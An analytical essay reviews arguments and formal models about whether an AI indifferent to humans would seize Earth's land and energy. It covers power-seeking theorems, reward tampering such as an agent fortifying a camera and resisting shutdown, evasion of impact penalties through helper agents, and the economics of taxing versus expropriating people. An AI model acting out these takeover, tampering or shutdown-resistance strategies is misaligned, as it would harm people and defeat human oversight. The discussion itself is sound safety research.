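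Making the AI care about the human region doesn't necessarily protect people. If it wants 1s there too, it either burns the bits or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. People who liked the pattern 1010 would lose it either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an AI's interest in the human region protects people only if the AI wants roughly what they want.

The toy example makes seizing resources very easy, though. Burning a bit uses no resources, nobody resists, and the AI can take its time because only the final state counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI would also gain by stripping the real Earth. A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. That is only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so an AI that planned to stay would want the land far more than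 the living matter on it.

They use this estimate to answer Frank Tipler, a physicist who claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. They reply that an AI would take the Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere, as long as it gained more than it lost by doing so. Soares repeated this reply in his 2023 essay. It is a good reply, but it doesn't work out how much the AI would lose by taking them. The model also predicts that the agent will trade with people as long as trade brings in more than force would.

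Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient. A real system has to rely on shortcuts and approximations, and might never find the plan that is best according to their model.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what agents with many different goals would have in common. They use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function, which represents its final goal, assigns a number to each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ.

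They define the power that a state s gives an agent as:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward from following the best possible plan from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent gets it without doing anything. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per period, since one unit of reward every period, starting next period, has a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ). POWER is therefore roughly how much reward per period we should expect an agent to be able to get from a given position if we don't know what it will want.

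Their main example is a world with eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance and two spots beyond it. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot as long as it likes. In the left-hand room, it can stay only at the lower spot and can visit the upper one at most every other period. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a patient agent with a γ of 0.99 has the following POWER.

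| Position | POWER |
|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 |
| Lower spot, left-hand room | 0.58 |
| Either spot, right-hand room | 0.67 |

An agent that has shut down gets the reward for that state, which is 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, it can settle at the better of two spots, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average. The average for the left-hand room falls between these because the agent can be in its upper spot only half the time.

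Turner and colleagues then prove that "most" reward functions favour having more options. To define "most", they take a reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. A choice is optimal for most reward functions if, whichever function they start with, at least as many of these arrangements favour that choice over the alternative as favour the alternative over it. For example, if one state carries a reward of 1 and the rest carry nothing, the reward could be in any of eight places. Shutting down is best for one of these placements, the left-hand room for three, and the right-hand room for another three. If the reward is on the starting state, the choice makes no difference.

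The paper's first theorems apply at any discount factor, but only in worlds with a symmetry where one choice opens up a relabelled copy of everything the other does. A broader theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. These agents tend to end up in whichever part of the world has more places to settle. Shutdown is only one such place, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

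The two-room example has only one agent, so it can't show an agent taking resources from others. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results that very patient agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but this is a conjecture they have not proved. They write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. They also state that their results do not prove that a superintelligence will seek power, partly because real systems rarely find optimal policies and rarely observe their whole environment.

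It is also not true by definition that agents seek POWER. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where the road north leads to a junction with a POWER of 3/4, and the road north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. The northern junction gives access to three destinations, and the north-eastern one gives access to two of the same three by a shorter route. Going north is best only when the third destination is the most rewarding, so an agent with random rewards has a 2/3 chance of preferring the road to less POWER.

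### Wanting, pursuing and stopping at nothing

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that strategic, intelligent agents will by default have "instrumental incentives" to gain and keep power. The philosopher Gallow warns in *Instrumental Divergence* that talk of incentives is ambiguous. Saying that an agent has an incentive to get something can mean that the agent would be better off with it, or that it would be rational to pursue it. Becoming a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

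Thorstad separates three claims that he thinks people run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it and needs its own argument. An agent can have a use for resources without pursuing them. In Gallow's example, an AI wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. A fleet of lorries might be useful to it, but acquiring one would delay the milk. And agents that do pursue power usually stop well short of catastrophe. Thorstad gives the example that he wouldn't rob a bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may care at least modestly about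 the people who live elsewhere.

Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't close these gaps. Turner and colleagues define POWER as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek as much of it as possible in order to save the whales. Their results about shutdown might explain why an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but not why it would try to disempower humanity. Keeping options open might even be a reason to spare people, since Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

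### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions at all. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything either room offers. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

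If this conclusion is right, we could easily avoid the danger by offering every AI a Dreamland. The more natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, and would value Dreamland no more than being switched off. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this response. But if adding states to Dreamland doesn't change what the agent does, then we can't infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

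Thorstad's other complaint is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what shuffled versions of those values would favour. He imagines meeting an old lady at a crossing, where he values helping her across at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't by luck that he has them the right way round. With only these two options, helping her is the best choice in one of the two possible arrangements of the values. If he could also blackmail her, valued at −150, or murder her, valued at −500, helping would be best in only six of the 24 arrangements, but she would be just as safe with him. In the same way, he argues, a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonable data, wouldn't be drawn towards disaster just because many disasters are possible.

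Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others, since designers try to specify good ones, but they suspect it may still be hard to pick one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Defenders can add that the count was only meant to describe an agent we know nothing about. How far training moves an AI from that starting point depends on how AI systems learn, which theorems of this kind don't cover.

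### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

Gallow models complete ignorance about a superintelligence's desires by treating them as a random draw from all the desires it could possibly have. Each complete way the world might go gets a random number for how much the agent likes it. These numbers all have the same average, and learning some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Gallow then asks what such an agent would choose.

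If we know nothing about an AI's desires, then in a single choice between two actions with different consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. For example, it is as likely to prefer calculating more digits of pi as to prefer using humanity's atoms for something else. With three or more actions, it is slightly biased towards those that leave less to chance. An action with a certain outcome is worth a single random number, which may be very high or very low. A gamble is worth an average of several such numbers, and averages fall nearer the middle, so the best option is more likely to be a certainty. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Acquiring resources doesn't obviously leave less to chance than going without them.

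In decisions with several stages, Gallow finds a bias towards preserving one's present desires and another towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, better technology or resources as such, and concludes that the two biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

The result for single choices is less damaging than it looks, because resources matter for what an agent can do later, and an agent facing a single choice has no later choices to make. The assumption that the numbers are unrelated is also strange. An agent with such desires might love a world with a billion completed runs and hate a world with a billion and one. Most things we would call goals rank similar worlds similarly, and many, like the calculating AI's, rank worlds by how much of something they contain. But anyone who restricts the argument to such goals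 is assuming something about what AIs will want, not predicting their behaviour from ignorance, and Gallow objects that such assumptions need evidence.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power differently and reaches a more favourable conclusion. On this definition, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

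Suppose an AI could bring about any one of three outcomes. It succeeds half the time with few resources and 80% of the time with ample resources. Whenever it fails, the other two outcomes are equally likely. It will prefer ample resources whichever outcome it wants, unless it likes all three equally. It will also take risks to get them. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected value is 0.625 with few resources and 0.85 with ample ones, so it would accept a risk of up to about 26% of its worst outcome to get ample resources.

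Dreamland does not undermine these two results, because it holds only a relabelled copy of what the rooms offer. An agent that entered it would lose the things it could have had in the rooms. When Tarsney loosens the definition to accept a relabelled copy, as Turner and colleagues' definition does, the result is weaker. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, but not always more likely.

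The strict definitions seldom apply, because nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that agents tend to pursue regardless of their goals can rank every pair of options. Predicting what an agent will do in the unranked cases requires knowing something about what it wants. Tarsney thinks the predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because if an agent could bring about almost any outcome, the alternatives would offer little that it didn't already have. The argument from resource seizure assumes an agent in this situation.

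### What an indifferent AI would do with the Earth

The claim that resources would help with a wide range of goals holds up well. Gallow finds it plausible for at least some of the things on Bostrom's list, and the exceptions, such as an agent that wants only to be switched off, are easy to recognise. But a wide range of agents would go after resources only under certain conditions. The agent has to plan ahead, more resources have to help it achieve its goal, and it has to gain more from them than it gives up to get them. The milk-delivering AI fails the last condition, but a superintelligence with cheap robots and a long-term project might easily meet all three.

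No theorem shows that AIs in general would pursue resources to the point of catastrophe. Tarsney defends the link between goals and power, but he is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, because it isn't clear that bad tendencies will be hard to train away. The argument from resource seizure, however, is only about an AI that gives human survival no weight, so it doesn't depend on a claim about AIs in general. Thorstad's examples of the old lady and the people in other countries don't apply to such an AI, because it lacks the reasons for restraint that they illustrate. His criticisms mainly concern how likely anyone is to build such an AI, which is a question about premise 1.

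Controlling the Earth also differs from using it up. An AI that had taken over could keep people alive without losing any power, since it could always change its mind later. Killing them would close off every future that contains people. The theorems about power and open options therefore support takeover better than extinction. People die when the AI uses up what it controls. In the Bit Universe, it uses up the last human bits because four 1s are better than three. Whether the calculating AI would do the same to the last farmland depends on whether its goal still rewards it for gaining a little more matter and energy after it has already taken a great deal.

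## Whether a limited goal would limit the appetite for resources

The calculating AI never has enough data centres, because each new one completes as many runs as the last. For most human goals, extra resources become less useful. A second house is worth less to its owner than the first, and someone who wants to visit a sister has no use for a hundred plane tickets. If an AI's goal also had a limit, one might expect it to stop taking resources long before it had taken all the farmland.

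### What one more data centre is worth

Goals differ in how much an agent that already has plenty of resources values one more unit. With a proportional goal, every extra unit is worth the same. With a diminishing goal, each extra unit is worth less than the one before but always worth something. With a capped goal, extra units are worth nothing once the agent has reached a target.

The table compares three versions of the calculating AI. The proportional version gains one unit of value from every data centre. The diminishing version gains one unit each time its number of data centres doubles. The capped version also gains one unit per data centre, but wants only as many runs as 100 data centres can complete.

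| Data centres already built | Value of one more: proportional | Value of one more: diminishing | Value of one more: capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0014 | 0 |

If data centres cost nothing, the proportional and diminishing versions would both keep building forever, but they would take very different risks. Suppose each has 1,000 data centres and could try to seize enough land for a million, but would end up with only one if it failed. The proportional AI would try if its chance of success were above about 1 in 1,000. The diminishing AI would want better than even odds, because it values 1,000 data centres at about 10 units and a million at only about 20. The capped AI wouldn't try at any odds.

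*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, likewise lists risk-averse preferences among those that give an AI little reason to make ambitious investments. But the argument from resource seizure assumes an AI that could prevail over humanity, and the less risk a takeover poses to the AI, the less its risk aversion protects people. So the capped goal is the one most likely to end the AI's appetite for resources.

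### A million runs, and then the checking

Bostrom argues that even a capped goal might not limit an AI's appetite for resources. In *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI that aims to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely sure it has succeeded, since its memory or senses might be wrong, so it always has some reason to carry on. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom makes the same point about an AI that wants only 32 paperclips.

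Suppose the calculating AI's goal is to complete exactly one million runs, and it maximises the probability of having done so. When it finishes, there is a 99.99% chance that it has got everything right. It could stop there, or it could build more computers to recheck its work, which would let it find and correct nine in ten of the remaining errors. Further rounds of checking might do the same.

| Rounds of checking | Probability of success | Gain from the latest round |
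|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | |
| 1 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 99.9999% | 0.000009 |
| 3 | 99.99999% | 0.0000009 |

This AI cares about nothing else, so it would choose a plan that brings even a tiny gain over one that brings none. It would need electricity to run the checks and defences to stop anyone from tampering with its records. If each round of checks took more equipment than the last, the AI would keep expanding even as the benefit shrank to almost nothing.

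Bostrom attaches two conditions. Using the extra resources must not take away anything the agent cares about, and no other action may have a higher expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Both conditions matter. Say that success is worth 1 to the AI and that each round of checking uses up something it values at 0.00001. The AI would carry out the first round, which adds 0.00009, but skip the second, which adds only 0.000009. If the AI also had a faint wish for human survival, worth 0.0002, that would outweigh all possible checking, which can never add more than 0.0001 in total.

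An indifferent AI has no such wish, and its other wishes would protect people only if those wishes conflicted with using up the Earth. For example, an AI that wanted a million runs and also as many paperclips as possible would soon stop checking so that it could build paperclip factories instead.

Bostrom's argument also works only if the AI acts on every gain in expected utility, however small. One reason to expect this is that a series of trades could supposedly lead any other agent into a guaranteed loss, and a highly capable AI would avoid that. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, argues that this reasoning fails. An AI might therefore be very capable and still treat a 99.99% chance of having met its goal as good enough.

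### A fortress around a camera

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an agent trained by reinforcement learning could seek all the Earth's energy even though its reward has a maximum. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

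The agent's reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees, and its experience fits both hypotheses because the two numbers have always matched. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When its reward matches the number on the paper, it learns that only what the camera sees affects the reward. From then on, its best plan is to make sure the camera sees a 1 for as long as possible.

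Cohen explains the argument's six assumptions in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast episode:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what information is worth.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera.
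4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. If it has a rich enough choice of actions, some course of action would probably let it take over the world.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Securing its reward would lead the agent to use all available energy because the risk of losing the reward never falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that more energy can always reduce the chance that something, such as "asteroids, cosmic rays, or meddling humans", will damage the camera. In the podcast, Cohen says that the agent would cut its risk of losing maximal reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million if it could. People would want some of the same energy to grow food, and by assumption 6 they would lose the contest for it.

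One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't just alter the part of its own memory that records the reward. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would still have to secure the computer against them. An agent like this has a better reason to keep expanding than the AI that checks its million runs, because it can always lose future reward, whereas that AI can't lose runs it has already completed.

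Critics mainly dispute what Cohen infers from assumption 1. They accept that an advanced agent could work out where its reward comes from, but deny that it would therefore want reward. Alex Turner, who led the work on POWER, makes this case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward over other things, for instance reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Training strengthens whatever a system was doing when the reward arrived, so a system rewarded for eating pizza may end up wanting pizza rather than reward. In 2023, Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of having it learn to predict the results of its actions.

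Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to learn from the score what counts as success in each game and then pursue that, which Cohen regards as pursuing reward. Cohen accepts that assumption 3 would fail for a chess program, because it would take it as given that winning brings reward and never consider the computer that keeps the score.

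The video games show that such an agent must use the score as evidence of what to do, but not that it would prefer a faked score to a real one once it knew the difference. Even if Turner is right, though, an agent might still have a motive to protect what it wants. An AI that wanted pizza to be available for the next million years would have no interest in the camera, but it could guard its ovens and wheat fields just as closely. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) proposes design principles that would remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward, but the agent might still have a motive to protect other things it wants.

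### Settling for good enough

People rarely look for the best possible option. Byron's *Satisficing and Maximizing* describes the economist Herbert Simon's argument that doing so in typical situations would take calculating skills no human has. They "satisfice" instead, meaning they accept an option that is good enough. A satisficing AI would stop once its expected result reached a set level, and would ignore the last 0.00009.

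Stuart Armstrong doubts that a satisficer would remain one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he considers an agent that is satisfied with an expected nine paperclips, for example when it is 90% sure it has made ten. If this agent can rewrite its own program, one acceptable plan is to turn itself into a maximiser and leave the rest of the planning until then. That may well be easier than finding another plan as a satisficer.

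A reader called BruceyB added a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected result is 8.5, below her target. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would turn down the nine and get ten, which would raise her expected result to 9 and meet her target.

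Other readers objected that an agent already at its target has no reason to change. That seems right, and the essay's title is too strong. But the agent has no reason to stay as it is either, because it treats all plans that reach the target as equally good. Its choice between a modest plan and seizing the whole Earth depends on how its designers told it to break ties. An agent with a target of nine expected paperclips should also be satisfied with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, since that averages out at ten. Its designers could prevent this by counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome, but the agent would then be maximising a capped goal, and Bostrom expects that kind of agent to keep checking.

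Even an agent that can't rewrite itself could build a separate maximiser. The calculating AI's easiest way to complete a million runs might be to launch a program that completes as many as it can. The program might reach a million within the hour and then take over the farmland to complete more, and the AI would have no motive to stop it because its own goal would already be met. One reader in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion suggested limiting the energy an AI may use, counting "all activity under its control". That limit would not cover a program that the AI had launched and no longer controlled.

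Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which Cohen recommended on the podcast, limits how hard an AI searches. It takes the range of plans a person might come up with, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from, say, the best 1%. If one in a million of those plans would be catastrophic, the chance of picking one would be only 1 in 10,000, even if all the catastrophic plans were in the top 1%. Over a thousand such choices, though, the risk would rise to nearly 10%. The AI also could never do much better than people at their best, so developers who wanted superhuman plans would be tempted to relax the limit.

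### Charging for side effects

Designers could also penalise an AI for changing the world too much. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli test such a penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The agent loses points whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In one small grid world, it took a longer route to avoid pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. The designers didn't have to list everything people value. The penalty also applies to seizing resources, because more resources would change how well the agent could pursue almost any goal.

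How well such a penalty works depends on the AI's goal. Suppose the penalty for ruining the Earth were a million units. A proportional AI that could build five million data centres by doing so would still come out four million units ahead. For the AI whose goal is exactly a million runs, a penalty of 0.001 would be enough, since checking could never gain it more than 0.0001.

The comparison with doing nothing also creates problems. An AI that had cured a disease might have a reason to let the patients die anyway, because they would have died without the AI. It could also avoid a penalty on changes to its own abilities by building a helper and then disabling part of itself. Its abilities would return to their original level, while the helper kept gathering resources.

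### Goals with an end date

An AI that has to complete a million runs by midnight has no reason to check them afterwards, because it can no longer correct any errors it finds. Bostrom notes that, in formal models, information that could never affect a decision is worth nothing. Asking for something "as soon as possible" gives less protection. Gallow's milk-delivering AI wouldn't waste time acquiring lorries before the delivery, but it would have unlimited time afterwards to make sure the milk had arrived and replace it if it hadn't.

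Short horizons also undermine the argument about the camera. An agent that cared only about its next five rewards would lose too much by giving one up to run an experiment, so assumption 4 would fail, and it would have little time to build a fortress. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent that cares only about reward in the current session and is sealed in a room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the session, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect that session's reward. They prove that, under one further assumption, the agent eventually learns this and so has no incentive to seek outside power. But the agent needs more computation than any real machine could perform, and it may take a while to learn that outside power is useless to it.

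Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a more practical version in *MONA* (2025). Their method trains a system to consider only the immediate reward for each step, while an overseer gives higher rewards to steps that look sensible in the long run. In a grid world where an agent could score more by blocking a camera, ordinary training taught it to block the camera and MONA did not. The system plans only as far ahead as its overseer does, which is a drawback for long projects such as building a railway or running a company. Developers therefore have a reason to lengthen the system's time horizon. Even with a one-year limit, a superintelligence could do a great deal of damage, and it would have no reason to switch off its machines when the deadline passed.

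None of these methods has yet been shown to restrain a superintelligence, though some work in small experiments. There is also debate about whether AI systems would have unlimited goals in the first place. In February 2026, a user of the forum where Armstrong's essay appeared asked in a post what concrete mechanisms could give them such goals. Whether an AI with a capped goal would seek more resources depends largely on what it has to give up to get them. A gain of 0.00009 is worth pursuing only if the AI can get land and electricity from their present owners while giving up almost nothing.

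## Taking or trading: when seizure would be the cheaper course

An AI that wanted farmland for its data centres could offer to buy it. People trade with others who are far more productive than they are, and both sides gain. Several writers have therefore disputed premise 3, that the AI would do better by taking resources than by trading for them or sharing them. Many of these disputes depend on comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous two centuries ago.

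### Trading with someone better at everything

Suppose the calculating AI and a mining town both need computer chips and copper. In a day, the AI can make 100 chips or mine 10 tonnes of copper, and the town can make 1 chip or mine 1 tonne. The AI is 100 times as productive as the town at making chips, but only 10 times as productive at mining copper. For each tonne of copper it mines, the AI gives up 10 chips, while the town gives up only 1. Economists call what a producer gives up its opportunity cost, and the town has a comparative advantage in copper because its opportunity cost is lower.

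Without trade, the AI might spend nine of ten days making chips and one mining, while the town spends five days on each. With trade, the town mines for all ten days and sells half its copper to the AI at 5 chips a tonne. The AI then has to mine for only half a day.

| After ten days | AI's chips | AI's copper (tonnes) | Town's chips | Town's copper (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 900 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
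| With trade | 925 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Any exchange rate between 1 and 10 chips a tonne would leave both sides better off. The AI gains even though the town is clumsy at the task, because trading frees the AI to do something more valuable.

### A job that doesn't pay enough to live on

The theorem shows that both sides do better by trading than they would on their own, but it doesn't guarantee either of them a minimum income. The AI would never give more than 10 chips for a tonne of copper, because beyond that it would do better to mine the copper itself. Ten days of the town's work therefore can't earn more than 100 chips, which the AI makes in one day. If the AI improved its mining to 50 tonnes a day, that maximum would drop to 20 chips, even though the town would still have its comparative advantage in copper. A town with its own fields could refuse the offer and live as before, but people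 who have to buy their food could not, and the AI might also bid for the farmland that grows it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a similar ceiling for a whole economy. Once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed for the same work. Suppose a robot could do a day's digging on 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Wear and tear aside, nobody would pay a human digger more than that electricity is worth. A person needs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day, and growing that food takes much more energy in sunlight because crops capture only a small part of it.

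Most economists are more optimistic than this, because automation has usually created at least as many opportunities as it has destroyed. According to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a technology that could replace people in every task, including tasks that don't exist yet, might break that pattern. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) accepts that wages may collapse but expects most people to end up much better off, partly because they also earn income from investments. Investment income would help as long as the machines' owners could enforce their ownership, but an AI able to prevail over humanity would pay dividends only if it had some reason to.

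### Horses

Something similar happened to working horses in England, according to an account quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had already taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove the machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled carts over short distances and worked in the mines. Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and by 1924 fewer than two million were left. Every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage was so low that "it did not pay for their feed".

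The fall was steeper in the United States. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. By 1954 they had about 4.1 million, according to 1954 agricultural census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026), a farming news service. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million.

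Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* uses the example of horses to show that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. If a horse costs more to feed than it earns, its owner has no economic reason to keep it alive, and its labour may no longer be available to trade.

Unlike horses, people can retrain, buy shares in a tractor company, turn down a job and decide whether to have children. They may also keep some work because other people prefer a human to do it. But a long record of working alongside machines doesn't guarantee that people will still be needed. In the English figures, the number of horses grew for most of a century while they worked alongside machines, and that growth was no guide to what would happen when a machine could do most of the remaining work.

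### Land the stronger party could use better

In Ricardo's example, England without trade needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, Portugal needs 170, and trade lowers both figures. The example leaves out the possibility that England conquers Portugal. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay that answers Yudkowsky, imagines a dictator who does this. The dictator would still have each country make what it was relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted. The essay concludes that the theorem never applied to horses, because it assumes that each side owns itself and can refuse to trade.

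The mining town example shows how much this assumption matters. Trade brings the AI 25 extra chips every ten days. If a factory on the town's land could make 50 chips a day, taking the land would bring in 500 chips in ten days. The AI would lose the 25 from trade, so it would still gain more by seizing the land if the seizure used up fewer than 475 chips. It could try to buy the land, but people would be unlikely to sell the last place they could live, and the AI could no longer use whatever it paid them for its own calculations.

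European settlers in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans on a large scale, but still took most of their land. As Yudkowsky observes, to the settlers, Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more than their land.

Comparative advantage therefore neither refutes nor supports premise 3. An AI could gain a good deal from people's work and still gain more from taking the land and energy that keep them alive. Its choice would depend on how seizure would affect its later income, a question economists have studied for human rulers.

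### Four situations, each worse for people

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this research to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson first assumes that people are fairly strong, then weakens their position step by step.

At the start, governments can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. Punishment has downsides for them, so they will carry it out only if letting the theft go would be worse. The AI buys its zinc if it expects them to punish theft, and steals it otherwise. Thompson applies the same reasoning to pollution, which takes clean air or water from people without paying for it. The threat of punishment doesn't restrain an AI that can evade or undo any punishment, as Thompson accepts,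 and the argument from resource seizure is about such an AI.

Thompson next supposes that several equally strong AIs each rule their own territory. People can't resist the local AI, but they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything drives them away and gets less from then on, so it may prefer to take a share small enough that they stay. For this to work, the rival has to take less than the local AI would, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. People also have to be able to carry away what the local AI wants. They can move their skills and some of their machinery, but not an ore body, a river or the sunlight that falls on a plain. The calculating AI wants building sites and cooling water, so it would benefit if the residents left, because it would not have to remove them.

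### Taxing or stealing

In the third situation, people have nowhere to go, because a single AI rules everything or the AIs collude. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the country's prosperity. A passing bandit takes all he can carry, but a ruler who expects to be there next year leaves the farmers enough to plant again, because his revenue depends on them.

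Thompson's condition for when an AI would behave like such a ruler uses four quantities:

- S is what the AI gets in the period when it seizes everything people have.
- T is what it gets in each period if it only taxes them, leaving them enough to want to go on producing.
- s is what it gets in each period after a seizure, when people have little reason to produce much.
- δ is the AI's discount factor, which earlier formulas wrote as γ.

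If the AI taxes forever, starting now, the total is worth T/(1 − δ) today. If it seizes everything now and lives off what remains, it gets S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing. The left-hand side is how much the AI's takings fall after a theft, discounted because the fall comes one period later.

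Suppose that S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. The AI gives up 70 today to avoid a later drop of 95, so it taxes if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would value endless taxation at 60 and a seizure at 105, so it would seize. One with a factor of 0.99 would value taxation at 3,000 and a seizure at 595.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. It might even limit its own powers, for example by fixing the tax rate in advance, so that people would be willing to invest and produce more. Training AIs to care only about the near future gives them less reason to build defenses around their reward, but on this view it could backfire, because a powerful AI would also have less reason to leave people anything.

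People who survived on these terms would not be free. Thompson points out that slavery fits the model as well as taxation does. A patient owner would feed, educate and give medical care to its slaves as long as that increased what it could extract from them. An argument that is only about extinction can allow for this future, because the people in it are alive.

### When the AI can work the mine itself

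Thompson's result depends on s being smaller than T. Thompson expects takings to drop after a theft because people who have lost everything will produce little zinc, or because the theft has destroyed their ability to produce it. That makes sense if zinc comes only from people. If the AI has mining robots, it can take over the deposit and run it without people, and s is then what the robots produce minus their upkeep.

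Thompson doesn't work through this case, but the same condition applies. With S still at 100 and T at 30, changing only s gives the following thresholds.

| Takings per period after a seizure (s) | Discount factor needed for the AI to prefer taxing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 | None below 1 |
| 40 | None below 1 |

Once s reaches T, the AI does better by stealing from the humans, however patient it is, because stealing gets it more in the first period and at least as much in every later period.

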